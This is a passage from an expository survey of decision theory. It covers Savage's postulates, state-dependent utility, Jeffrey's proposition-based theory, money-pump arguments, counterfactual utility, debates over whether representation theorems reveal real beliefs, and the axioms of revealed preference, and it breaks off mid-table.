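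By the theorem, anyone who satisfies all seven postulates ranks acts by expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are fixed apart from the choice of zero and unit. Unlike Ramsey, Savage needs infinitely many states but can work with as few as two outcomes.

### Constant acts

A *constant act* yields the same outcome in every state. Savage's basic relation ranks acts, so he needs constant acts to define a ranking of outcomes. He defines a person as preferring one outcome to another if she prefers the act that always yields the first to the act that always yields the second. P3, P4 and P7 all depend on this definition.

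Many constant acts are impossible. In the omelet example, one gives the cook a six-egg omelet in every state, including the one in which the sixth egg is rotten. Nobody can choose such an act, and it isn't obvious how the cook should rank it. Fishburn adds that the outcomes possible in one state may have nothing in common with those possible in another. Savage was not greatly troubled, since he thought people could make the comparisons his postulates require.

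The remedy for P3 makes this problem worse. If we distinguish lemonade in hot weather from lemonade in cold weather, Savage's theory requires an act that yields lemonade in hot weather even when the weekend is cold. Adding detail to the outcomes makes P3 more reasonable, but it also gives a person more of these nonsensical acts to rank.

Gaifman and Liu offer a solution to the problem in *Context-dependent Utilities*, and in later work they proved that, for acts with finitely many outcomes, two constant acts are enough if one is better than the other. Two might be enough because they serve as a good prize and a bad prize, and the person's bets with them show which events she thinks more likely. We can then measure an outcome that is possible only in the rain by comparing it with a bet between the two prizes that also takes place in the rain. If she finds a walk in the rain as good as a bet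 that yields the good prize in three quarters of the rainy states, the walk has a utility of 0.75 on a scale from the bad prize to the good one. We never have to ask what she thinks of a walk in the rain when it is dry. Each prize must still be worth the same in every state, or her bets won't reveal her beliefs.

### Why the choices do not fix the beliefs

Savage's theorem derives a unique probability function from a person's choices only because it limits her utility functions to those that are the same in every state. We can drop this condition, called *state-independence*, without changing how she ranks acts, so her choices alone do not reveal her probabilities.

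Suppose there are two states, and Savage's theorem gives each a probability of 1/2. An act that yields x in the first state and y in the second then has an expected utility of ½ · u(x) + ½ · u(y). But

½ · u(x) + ½ · u(y) = ⅔ · ¾u(x) + ⅓ · 3/2 u(y).

So we can describe the same person as giving the states probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, with utilities of 3u/4 in the first state and 3u/2 in the second. Every act has the same expected utility on both descriptions. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that we can replace each state's probability p with any positive probability q, as long as the new probabilities add up to 1, and multiply the utilities in that state by p/q. The ranking of acts stays the same, so the new probabilities fit the person's choices perfectly.

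P3 and P4 can't rule out the second description, because they are conditions on the ranking, and the ranking hasn't changed. P3 rules out a preference between lemonade and cocoa that reverses with the weather, and P4 rules out an umbrella gaining more value from rain than other prizes do. Both axioms still hold if everything matters twice as much in one state as in another.

The economist Robert Aumann raised a related difficulty in his *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which appeared in a 1987 book by the economist Jacques Drèze. In Aumann's example, a man loves his wife, who must undergo an operation that he believes she has an even chance of surviving. If he can win $100 by betting correctly on either her survival or a coin toss, he may well bet on her survival, because the money would mean little to him if she died.

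Suppose a man thinks his wife has a 1/2 chance of surviving an operation, and any sum of money is worth half as much to him if she dies. Winning $100 if she survives then has twice the expected utility for him of winning $100 if she dies. An observer who assumes that money has the same utility to him in both cases will conclude that he thinks survival is twice as likely as death, and so puts its probability at 2/3. The observer overestimates the man's optimism by ignoring how his wife's death would change the value of money to him.

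In his reply, Savage defended describing consequences in a way that would let people compare them across states. He admitted it might seem grotesque to say that he wouldn't mind being hanged as long as it did no harm to his health or reputation, but talking like this allowed him to consider the danger of hanging within his theory. The reply is relevant mainly to P3 and constant acts. However finely the husband describes his outcomes, an observer can still double all the utilities in one state and halve its probability relative to the other.

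An observer who always chooses the description with constant utilities can reach two different sets of probabilities for the same person, as Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990. In their example, which Baccelli adapts, a pound buys one dollar in state A and two dollars in state B, and a woman is indifferent between winning £1 in state A and winning £1 in state B. An observer who assumes that a pound is worth the same to her in both states gives each state a probability of 1/2. A second observer offers her bets in dollars and finds her indifferent between $1 in state A and $2 in state B, since each amount is worth a pound in its state. If this observer assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, A must be twice as likely as B, and the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

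Her bets in pounds satisfy Savage's postulates, and so do her bets in dollars. An observer who allowed prizes in both currencies would find a violation of P4, because she is indifferent about which state pays her a pound but not about which state pays her a dollar. He could infer that the value to her of at least one currency differs between states, but not which currency.

Ramsey's method has the same weakness. Suppose someone is indifferent between "a holiday in Cardiff if heads, Amsterdam if tails" and the reverse, and the same is true of every other pair of cities. We would observe this if she gave heads a probability of 1/2, but also if she gave heads a probability of 2/3 and cared half as much about holidays after heads as after tails. Ethical neutrality is supposed to exclude the second possibility, but as Baccelli points out, assuming it holds amounts to assuming the problem is solved.

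Drèze looked for a solution in cases where a person can influence which state occurs, which economists call "moral hazard". In the earlier example, the person's probabilities were 1/2 and 1/2, and the rival description gave 2/3 and 1/3. The rival description multiplies the probability of the first state by 4/3 and that of the second by 2/3. If some acts let her raise the probability of the first state to 3/4, leaving 1/4 for the second, the same multiplication gives 1 and 1/6. These add up to more than 1 and so can't be probabilities, which rules out the rival description. In general, Baccelli shows, no rival description works if she can influence the states in at least as many independent ways as there are states. The result assumes that exerting this influence doesn't lower her utility, or always lowers it by the same amount, and that the effect of a state on her utilities doesn't depend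 on which act she chose.

Drèze and others thought that beliefs could be identified only in such cases. Baccelli disagrees, because the arithmetic works whenever a person evaluates different acts with different probabilities, and some people may do this even when they have no influence over events. A very cautious person, for example, might have a range of probabilities in mind and judge each act by whichever of them makes it look worst. Her choices can then reveal the range, although it may partly reflect her dislike of uncertainty, not only her beliefs. This method can't identify the beliefs of people who maximise expected utility, the people Savage's theorem describes, when they have no influence over events.

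The economist Edi Karni is more sceptical of Savage's probabilities. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Karni argues that they are unique only because Savage implicitly assumes that constant acts have constant utility. Karni regards this assumption as a convention that the axioms don't imply and that doesn't affect anyone's choices. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) use imaginary lotteries as further evidence. We could ask the husband to rank lotteries with stated chances, whose prizes are combinations such as "she survives and I win $100" or "she dies and I win $100". His answers would show how much utility the money adds in each case, and his actual bets would then reveal his beliefs. But nobody can offer him such a lottery, so we have to rely on what he says he would prefer, and accepting that evidence means giving up the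 idea that choices alone reveal beliefs.

### Ranking propositions

In 1965, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that uses propositions, such as "It will rain tomorrow" and "I will take my umbrella", in place of separate acts, states and outcomes. A person believes propositions to some degree and also finds them more or less desirable. An act is a proposition that the person can make true. Preferring one proposition to another roughly means finding it better news.

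The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if it were true. If p₁ to pₙ are those ways, then

Des(p) = P(p₁ given p) · Des(p₁) + … + P(pₙ given p) · Des(pₙ).

Suppose the smoker gives herself a 50 per cent chance of a long life if she smokes and an 80 per cent chance if she quits. The desirability of smoking is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and the desirability of quitting is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8, so she should quit. This calculation resolves the smoker problem because it doesn't require states that her choice leaves unaffected.

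Constant acts are also unnecessary. The smoker has to rank only propositions that she considers possible, so she doesn't have to rank having hot-weather lemonade in the cold. Her tastes may depend on anything, because the propositions can be as detailed as her tastes. "The husband wins $100 and his wife survives" and "the husband wins $100 and his wife dies" are different propositions, and no axiom requires the money to add the same value to both.

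The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in 1966. Besides completeness, transitivity and continuity, the theorem assumes two conditions. *Averaging* says that if p and q can't both be true, then "p or q" ranks between them, or level with them if they are equally good. *Impartiality* concerns a test of equal probability. Suppose that p and q are equally desirable, and that r is better than either and incompatible with both. If "p or r" is as good as "q or r", then p and q must be equally likely, since otherwise the less likely of the two would leave a greater chance of r. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result with any other proposition in place of r. Jeffrey wrote that "the axiom is there because we need it", and did not claim that it was obvious.

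The theorem also requires that we can always divide a possible proposition into more specific ones. Coin tosses again make this possible, since we can divide any way for it to rain tomorrow into one where another coin lands heads and one where it lands tails.

Bolker's uniqueness result is weaker than Savage's. Here are two descriptions of someone's attitudes to tomorrow's weather.

| | Probability (first) | Desirability (first) | Probability (second) | Desirability (second) |
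|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.4 | 3 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Not fine | 0.6 | −2 | 0.3 | −7 |

We get the second description from the first by multiplying the probability of each proposition by 1 + d/4, where d is its desirability, and changing its desirability to 7d/(d + 4). The new probabilities still add up correctly, and the new desirabilities are still probability-weighted averages. As long as every proposition has a desirability above −4, 7d/(d + 4) increases with d, so the two descriptions rank all propositions in the same order. Yet the person expects bad weather on the first description and good weather on the second.

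There is less freedom in choosing the probabilities here than with the husband's bets, where any positive probabilities would do, because the new probabilities have to come from the old ones by a formula of this type. If the person's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, there is no freedom at all, because no formula of this type can change the probabilities and keep them all positive.

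Economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this lack of uniqueness may be one of the main reasons. The philosopher James Joyce sees it as a merit, because he doesn't think we should expect reasonable conditions on preference to settle what somebody believes. If we want unique probabilities, we can follow Joyce and add axioms about which propositions the person finds more likely. Another philosopher, Richard Bradley, gets them from preferences alone by having the person also rank conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, the match will be cancelled".

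Fishburn's main objection is that Jeffrey's theory treats a person's own choices as if she were predicting them from outside. Suppose a woman can either fly or take the bus, and prefers to fly. The theory gives "I take the bus" some probability, so by averaging it ranks "I fly or take the bus" strictly below "I fly". But if the choice is up to her, having both options seems no worse than flying, because she will fly.

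### Foreseeing a change of taste

So far tastes have varied with the weather or the fate of a patient, but what a person will like next year is also a fact about the world, and she may be uncertain about it. Suppose someone is considering a season ticket for the opera. She now prefers the opera to the cinema, but she may lose her taste for it before the season ends.

In Savage's theory we can treat the loss of her taste for opera as a state. If an evening at the opera counts as a single outcome, she will probably violate P3, since she prefers the cinema in states where opera bores her. We can satisfy P3 by distinguishing "opera while I enjoy it" from "opera while it bores me", but then she has to rank an act that gives her enjoyable evenings at the opera in states where opera bores her. And if frequent visits would help preserve her taste, her choice influences the states, so she can go wrong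 by applying the sure-thing principle, as the smoker did.

A general loss of enthusiasm is harder to detect. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she will lose interest in going out by next year, and she now values any outing half as much if it would take place after she has lost interest. Like the husband, she can satisfy all of Savage's postulates. An observer who assumes that outings have constant utility will put her probability of losing interest at 1/3 instead of 1/2, and so overestimate her confidence that her tastes will last.

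To measure her belief that she will lose interest, Ramsey's method requires a prize that is worth the same to her whether or not she does. Opera tickets are unsuitable. Money might work, but if she spends most of it on going out, its value to her also depends on whether she loses interest.

Jeffrey's theory describes her situation most easily. "I buy the season ticket and come to find opera boring" is an ordinary proposition, which she can think more or less likely and more or less desirable. Its probability may depend on whether she buys the ticket. But all these desirabilities reflect her tastes when she decides. If she dreads becoming someone who finds opera boring, the proposition gets a low desirability, even though by then she might be happy at the cinema. The theory has no second ranking for the person she would become, and without violating its axioms she could be certain that next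 year she will rank everything in reverse.

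## From the theorems to claims about rationality and the mind

The representation theorems are about rankings, but philosophers and economists have often used them to support claims about how people should choose and what goes on in their minds. The usual argument runs as follows.

1. A rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility, with certain probabilities and utilities.
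3. Therefore, a rational person has those degrees of belief and those utilities, and she maximises expected utility.

Premise 2 is the representation theorem, which has been proved, but premise 1 is a claim about rationality and needs a separate argument. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because we may be able to represent someone as having beliefs that she doesn't have.

### Money pumps and foresight

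The main support for premise 1 comes from money pumps. The stamp collector who went round a circle of trades lost thirty cents, but she didn't know what the dealer would offer next. If she had known, she would have stopped after the first exchange, when she held stamp C, because taking B would only lead her to buy back A, and she prefers C to A.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) agrees that it need not be irrational to lose money to someone who knows more than you. He therefore looks for money pumps that work on people who know every offer in advance. One applies to his example of a candidate for a university job in 1955 who is considering three contracts.

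| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | full professor | $5,000 |
| B | associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | assistant professor | $6,000 |

She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more.

She holds contract A. The dean tells her that he will make up to three offers and stop as soon as she accepts one. First, she can pay $20 to keep A. If she refuses, she can exchange A for B. If she refuses that too, she can exchange A for C.

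She works backwards from the last offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between A with a $20 fee and B. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays the fee, even though she could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

Gustafsson stipulates that preferences in such cases are "held constant throughout", and the argument depends on this stipulation. A second candidate might rank the contracts A, B, C but know that by the third offer she will care more about money and prefer C to A. Like the first candidate, she expects to take B at the second offer and C at the third, so she pays $20 to keep A. Yet her ranking is transitive at every moment. The payment is therefore evidence of a circular preference only if we know that the candidate's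 tastes are stable.

Some critics object that people may revise their preferences to escape the money pump. Gustafsson replies that if the first candidate has to give up her circular preferences to avoid losing money, the argument against them has succeeded. That is a good reply to someone who defends circular preferences, but it doesn't apply to the second candidate, who has no circular preferences to give up.

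The philosopher Brian Hedden compares people exploited over time with the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does what is best by his own standards, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, but we don't call either irrational. Gustafsson answers that the players get into trouble because they want different things, whereas the candidate wants the same things at every offer and should be able to cooperate with herself. This answer fails for the second candidate, and Hedden's comparison fits her well, because what she wants now conflicts with what she will want later.

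Even when tastes are fixed, the standard money pump rules out only cycles of strict preference. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that it therefore does not fully defend transitivity. The drinker who is indifferent between neighbouring cups of coffee, but prefers the first cup to the last, violates transitivity without having such a cycle. In 2010 Gustafsson extended the argument to these cases by replacing the options with lotteries. His later book offers money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity.

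### The decision-tree argument for independence

The argument for independence uses a decision tree, which sets out a person's choices and the chance events between them in order. We can apply it to two lotteries from Allais's example. L3 gives a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and L4 gives a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. A woman prefers L3 to L4, but she also prefers $2,400 for certain to a gamble with 33 chances in 34 of winning $2,500. Independence forbids this combination of preferences, because L3 is a 34 per cent chance of playing the gamble and L4 is a 34 per cent chance of getting the certain $2,400.

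She holds L3, and a dealer tells her his plan. She can pay him $1 now to leave her alone. If she refuses, he will look at the winning ticket and tell her whether it is one of tickets 1 to 34, the only ones that could win her a prize. If it is, he will offer her $2,400 for her lottery, which will then give her a 33 in 34 chance of winning $2,500.

She knows that she would accept the $2,400. Refusing to pay the dealer therefore leaves her with a 34 per cent chance of $2,400, which is L4. If she prefers L3 to L4 by more than a dollar, she pays him. But she could have kept L3 for nothing by refusing both offers.

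Allais's subjects express preferences only within each pair of lotteries, so they need not share this woman's preference for the certain $2,400 over the gamble. Gustafsson's argument against them uses a longer decision tree, in which an additional coin toss decides which pair they face.

This argument also needs stable preferences. Let $0 have a utility of 0 and $2,500 a utility of 1, and suppose another woman gives $2,400 a utility of 0.96. L3 is worth 0.33 to her and L4 is worth 0.34 × 0.96 = 0.3264. As independence requires, she also prefers the 33 chances in 34, worth about 0.971, to the certain $2,400. But she knows that the news about the ticket would make her more cautious and raise her utility for $2,400 to 0.98, and that she would then sell her lottery. She still pays the dealer now if losing a dollar would lower her expected utility by less than 0.0036. Her preferences satisfy independence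 both before and after the news, yet she pays for something she could have kept.

Both trees assume that people consider only what they can still get. Someone who resolved at the start to refuse every offer, and kept to that resolution, would lose nothing. Gustafsson argues that keeping to it would be irrational, because once the dealer is offering $2,400 and the woman prefers it to her lottery, her earlier plan alone gives her no reason to refuse.

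### Paying to swap back

In March a man trades his guitar and £10 for a neighbour's keyboard. By June he has lost interest in the keyboard, and he pays another £10 to trade it back for the guitar. He has what he started with but is £20 poorer, like a victim of a money pump.

Yet he can't have had a circular preference. A person's preferences among three stamps can be circular and stay the same throughout the trades, but nobody can strictly prefer each of two instruments to the other at the same time. If both payments expressed strict preferences between the same two things, his preference must have changed.

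If he did not foresee the change, it is hard to see what he did wrong. In March he paid for an instrument he wanted and had the use of it for three months. In June he bought back the other, which he wanted by then. In a money-pump argument, a loss is a sign of irrationality only if the person knew in advance what choices he would face, and this man didn't know what he would want.

Suppose that both exchanges concern an instrument he will receive in December, and that he knew in March that he would change his mind in June. He never gets to play the keyboard, so his £20 buys him nothing. In both months, he would rather have the guitar in December than have the guitar and £20 less. This does look irrational, but the fault is in his planning. If he had looked ahead, he would have seen that the first exchange would only lead to the second, and he would have refused it. Nothing suggests that his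 ranking in either month violated an axiom.

Money-pump arguments thus support the axioms, at best, as conditions on a person's preferences at one time. They don't show that she must keep those preferences, and Gustafsson himself sees nothing irrational in revising preferences.

### Redescribing the options

Another response is to deny that the man returned to the same option. A guitar from June onwards differs from a guitar from March onwards, so perhaps he never reversed a preference.

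A shopper takes a loaf of bread on Monday when she could have had a bag of rice for the same price. On Tuesday she takes the rice when she could have had the bread. If the goods are bread and rice, no single strict ranking fits her choices. But if we count Monday's bread, Monday's rice, Tuesday's bread and Tuesday's rice as four different goods, her choices are consistent, because she chose Monday's bread over Monday's rice and Tuesday's rice over Tuesday's bread.

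We have good reasons to distinguish goods by date. A hungry person would rather have bread today than bread tomorrow, and we couldn't describe that preference if the two were the same good. But if she chooses each day only among that day's goods, no good comes up twice, and nothing she does can violate transitivity. We also can't use Monday's choice to predict Wednesday's, since she has never chosen between Wednesday's bread and Wednesday's rice before.

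We can also include regret in the outcome. The candidate prefers A with a $20 fee to B, but she could still say she prefers B to "A with a $20 fee when I could have had A for nothing", and so refuse the dean's first offer. In the LessWrong forum discussion *a confusion about preference orderings*, one contributor goes further and treats whole histories as the things people rank. Someone who pays to cycle from A to B to C forever may then be rational, because he may like that history best.

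*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) develops a version of this idea in detail. Its example is a doctor who must choose between a standard treatment and an experimental drug. If the patient dies after taking the drug, he might have survived on the standard treatment or died anyway. A doctor who wants above all to do no harm will think a death worse if the standard treatment would have prevented it. Ordinarily we would count both cases as one outcome, "the patient took the drug and died", but Koch and colleagues count them as two because their outcomes include what would have happened under the other treatment.

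They prove that a person who maximises expected utility over these richer outcomes satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If we record only what actually happened, the same person can violate the axioms, including transitivity.

The approach can also account for a version of Allais's example that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested. Most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Most also preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair divides the chances in the first pair by four, so this pattern violates independence. Koch and colleagues use a utility function in which regret at missing a sum of money counts for more than pleasure at gaining it. Someone who turns down the certain $3,000 and wins nothing will know that she gave up $3,000. In the second pair she may regret either choice,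 and missing $4,000 is worse than missing $3,000. "Nothing, when I would have had $3,000" and "nothing, when I would have had nothing anyway" are now different outcomes, so the pattern no longer violates independence.

The axioms still constrain choices after this kind of redescription. The richer outcomes can occur again, since a second patient may also die of a drug when the standard treatment would have saved him. If the doctor ranks the same lotteries differently the second time, his choices conflict. Koch and colleagues identify an additional axiom that holds only for people who don't care what would have happened otherwise, which distinguishes them from the doctor.

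The axioms become empty if we may divide up outcomes however we like after seeing what someone chose, because, as Gustafsson notes, every sequence of choices would then be compatible with them. The philosopher John Broome therefore proposed that we treat two outcomes as different if and only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson prefers to treat them as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. His rule also separates outcomes so unlike each other that a rational person couldn't rank them.

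Either rule allows some redescriptions and excludes others. Gustafsson discusses an example by the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. If "Abigail gets the treat" is a single outcome, she violates independence. But it is reasonable to care about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". Gustafsson thinks the candidate's regret is different. If she refuses to pay, she expects to give up A anyway, so she has already lost the chance to keep it without paying, and it would be irrational to care about that loss for its own sake.

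Gustafsson acknowledges a drawback of these limits: we can no longer apply the axioms to preferences without first deciding what a rational person may care about. That can be hard to decide in general. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil criticised counterfactual utilities with a game of Russian roulette in which a player can choose a 5/6 or a 6/7 chance of survival. A utility function that gives only half as much weight to lives saved by the second option recommends the first, which seems absurd. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can release defendants before trial or demand cash bail. If the outcomes under the two options are independent, bail prevents about 14 per cent of defendants from being rearrested but causes the rearrest of about 12 per cent who would otherwise not have been. A judge who especially wants to avoid harm by the state might reasonably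 release them. The formal structure is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to decide which preference is reasonable.

The proposed limits also don't stop us from writing a person's taste into the outcome. Anyone can rationally prefer "bread while I like bread" to "bread while I am sick of it". In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew does something similar for people who don't know how much they will like a new experience, such as eating Vegemite. He adds a description of the person's utility function to each state of the world and gives each outcome the value that function assigns to it, so one overall utility function can cover many possible tastes.

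This helps a person deciding what to do, because she can look for evidence about her own tastes and assign probabilities to them. It is less helpful to an observer whose only evidence is what she buys. If she takes bread, he says that she was in a state of liking bread, and if she takes rice, he says that she wasn't, so no purchase could prove him wrong. He needs some other way to find out which state she is in, such as asking her before she goes to the shop.

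### From representation to reality

If a person's preferences do satisfy the axioms, at one time and under a sensible description of the options, the theorem supplies a probability function and a utility function. The conclusion of the original argument was that she really has those beliefs and utilities.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that this doesn't follow. Representing a cash machine as a hard-working bank clerk wouldn't make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, understood as dispositions to act, unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would do so, yet he acts to keep her safe. The theorem derives beliefs and utilities from his preferences alone, so it assigns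 him the ones he had before the blow.

Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) raises a related problem. Preferences that satisfy the axioms also fit degrees of belief that do not obey the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that the person maximises expected utility. In the omelet example, we described the cook as believing to degree 0.9 that the egg is good and to degree 0.1 that it is rotten. We could instead square these numbers and say that his degrees of belief are 0.81 and 0.01, which aren't probabilities because they don't add up to 1. If we also say that he multiplies each utility by the square root of his degree of belief, he still values the bowl at 9 and the saucer at 8.8, and both descriptions fit all his choices.

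Savage's uniqueness result does not exclude the second description, because the result covers only descriptions that use probabilities and expected utility. This problem also differs from the one with the husband's bets, where both descriptions used probabilities.

The conclusion requires a further premise, that the representation is accurate. Meacham and Weisberg consider several ways to defend this premise. If it means that people actually have the beliefs and utilities in the theorem, it conflicts with evidence that people regularly violate the axioms. People may also act in ways that are hard to reconcile with expected utility. For example, many would cross town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not to save $10 on a computer that costs $2,295. Even if the theory is meant only as an approximation, rival theories, including a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, predict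 people's choices better, according to Meacham and Weisberg.

If the premise concerns only people who satisfy the axioms, we have little evidence about what their minds would be like. They might arrive at their preferences by some rule other than maximizing expected utility, or their utilities might depend on the state of the world in a way that Savage's theorem leaves out.

The remaining option is to define a person's degrees of belief and utilities as whatever the theorem assigns to her. This makes the premise true, but the conclusion can no longer serve as advice, because anyone who has degrees of belief and utilities in this sense already maximises expected utility, and a person who violates the axioms doesn't have them at all.

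Some philosophers have tried to do without the premise. David Christensen replaces it with the principle that people should prefer to bet on whatever they think more likely. He argues that someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms can follow this principle of rationality only if her degrees of belief are probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the principle depends only on how her degrees of belief are ordered. The cook's 0.81 and 0.01 are in the same order as 0.9 and 0.1, and squaring all his other degrees of belief would preserve their order too.

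Zynda responds by accepting that only the order is real. The cook thinks that a good egg is more likely than a rotten one, and the two descriptions otherwise differ only in notation. On this view rationality can still constrain the order. For example, if rain is more likely than snow, "rain or fog" should be more likely than "snow or fog", provided that fog can't occur together with either. But Meacham and Weisberg object that we could then no longer say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, or that she is more confident of it than her sister is. Such differences matter, since people may hesitate over a bet when two possibilities seem almost equally likely and choose at once when they don't.

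Elliott takes up the question of notation in a later draft, *realism and representations in decision theory*, and proposes an account of when two representations mean the same thing. Without such an account, Elliott argues, it is unclear even what the usual probabilistic description means.

A more modest conclusion would be that rational people choose *as if* they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg think that the theorem is then superfluous, because this conclusion only repeats premise 1, that their preferences should satisfy the axioms. They are right that the theorem gives no extra reason to accept the axioms, but we can still use it to work out what follows from them, as when one matching chance let us predict the traveller's choices among lotteries nobody had offered her. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes justifying claims about rational belief and desire from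 measuring those attitudes. The theorem may help with measurement if we have other grounds to think that a person roughly maximises expected utility, though it can't supply those grounds.

### Expected utility without a representation theorem

One way to show that people should maximise expected utility is to start with their beliefs and utilities and work towards their preferences. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, does this with a few principles. Under the basic one, *dominance*, a person should prefer an act that gives her a better outcome in every state. Dominance alone settles few decisions. It doesn't settle the cook's, since the bowl is better if the egg is good and the saucer is better if it isn't.

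Easwaran therefore adds principles that require indifference. The most important concerns *trade-offs*. If two states are equally likely, a person should be indifferent to lowering an act's utility in one and raising it by the same amount in the other.

Let us divide the omelet's states into ten equally likely parts. The egg is good in nine of them and rotten in one.

| | Each of the nine good parts | The rotten part |
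|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 10 | 0 |
| Bowl after trade-offs | 9 | 9 |
| Saucer | 9 | 7 |
| Saucer after trade-offs | 8.8 | 8.8 |

For the bowl, we move one unit of utility from each of the nine good parts to the rotten part, which leaves 9 in every part. For the saucer, we move 0.2 from each, which leaves 8.8 in every part. These are the expected utilities we calculated before. The cook should be indifferent to all these changes. The adjusted bowl is better than the adjusted saucer in every part, so by dominance he should prefer it, and he should therefore prefer the original bowl to the original saucer. Easwaran proves that this method works for any two acts whose utilities have upper and lower limits, as long as we can keep dividing the states into less probable ones.

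The method also handles some acts that have no finite expected utility. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and gets 2ⁿ units of utility if this happens on the *n*th toss. The game's expected utility is infinite, and it stays infinite if we add a separate coin toss that wins her 3 units or loses her 1. Standard theory can't compare the two games, but a trade-off turns the extra toss into a certain gain of 1, so she should prefer the game that includes it.

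Easwaran avoids Meacham and Weisberg's objection because he never infers beliefs or utilities from preferences. The disputed step in his argument is instead the trade-off principle. A cautious person might insist that a unit of utility matters more in a bad state than in a good one, and Easwaran suggests that a weaker principle could accommodate her. He also has to assume that differences in utility are meaningful independently of anyone's preferences among gambles. He leaves open which facts about a person determine these differences, and concedes that the answer might lead back to a representation theorem.

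His approach makes a change of taste easy to describe. Once the cook in the earlier example minds washing up less, the same principles require him to prefer the saucer. They relate his preferences at any time to his utilities at that time, and nobody has to combine choices he made on different days. But an observer has to find out the cook's utilities in some other way.

### What a change of taste would be

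What counts as a change of taste depends on whether a utility function only summarises a person's choices or measures a mental state, roughly how much she wants each outcome.

Pettigrew contrasts a "preference-first" conception of decision theory with a "deliberative" one. They differ over whether a person can appeal to her utilities to justify her preferences. On the preference-first conception, a woman who prefers the sea to the mountains has a higher utility for the sea *because* she prefers it, so her utilities can't justify the preference. On the deliberative conception, she can consult her beliefs and utilities to decide what to prefer. Preference-first theorists, as Pettigrew describes them, still regard preferences as real mental states, whereas a strict behaviourist would say that preferences are only patterns of choice.

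For a behaviourist, the man with the guitar changed his taste if he was disposed to choose the keyboard in March and the guitar in June, and no change in his beliefs explains the difference. Dispositions matter here because his actual choices are equally consistent with his always having preferred keyboards in March and guitars in June. To distinguish these descriptions, we need to know what he would have chosen in March if asked which instrument he wanted for June.

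If preferences are mental states that explain choices, a person's tastes can change without their choices changing. A woman who no longer enjoys coffee may go on buying it out of habit. A person's choices can also change when their tastes have not, as when a man on a diet eats a slice of cake at a party although he still wants, on balance, to keep to the diet. He may describe this as a lapse rather than a change in what he wants.

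A behaviourist can say that the dieter's utilities changed at the party and changed back afterwards, so he maximised utility throughout. Meacham and Weisberg object that we don't ordinarily explain apparently irrational behaviour by supposing that someone's utility function is highly unstable. We look for an impulse, a habit or a bias that interfered with what he wanted. If these count as part of his utility, then whatever he does will maximise it, and advising him to maximise it is useless.

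Treating utility as a mental state avoids this result, but it makes changes of taste harder to detect. The man's choice of cake could be either a lapse or a change of mind. To tell which, we would have to consider what he says, whether he regrets the choice, and whether he takes steps to avoid cake next time, and any of these could mislead us. The difference matters to a friend who wants to help him get what he wants, though not to a caterer who wants to know how many slices to order.

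## Revealed preference and the tests of consistent choice

In 1938 Samuelson tried to build the theory of consumer demand using only records of what people choose. Many different tastes could explain any one purchase, but two or more purchases can be inconsistent with each other. The axioms of revealed preference specify which combinations of purchases no single utility function can explain.

### The weak, strong and generalised axioms

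Let qₜ be the bundle a shopper buys in period t, and pₜ the list of prices in that period. We write pₜ·qₛ for the cost of the bundle from period s at period t's prices, found by multiplying each quantity by its price and adding the results. If pₜ·qₛ is no more than pₜ·qₜ, she could have afforded qₛ when she bought qₜ, so she reveals a preference for qₜ over qₛ. The preference is strict if qₛ would have cost less than qₜ.

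*Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) credits the three main axioms to Samuelson in 1938, Houthakker in 1950 and Varian in 1982.

The *weak axiom* (WARP) forbids reversals between two bundles. If a consumer buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she must not buy the second when she can afford the first. Many recent studies use a more lenient version that counts a reversal only if at least one of the two preferences is strict.

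The *strong axiom* (SARP) extends this to chains of any length. If she reveals a preference for A over B, B over C and C over D, she must not reveal a preference for D over A.

The *generalised axiom* (GARP) forbids such a cycle only if at least one preference in it is strict. Suppose two brands of rice cost the same, she finds them equally good, and she buys one this week and the other next week. She violates the strong axiom but not GARP, because GARP allows indifference.

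Here is a record that violates all three axioms.

| | Coffee | Tea | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
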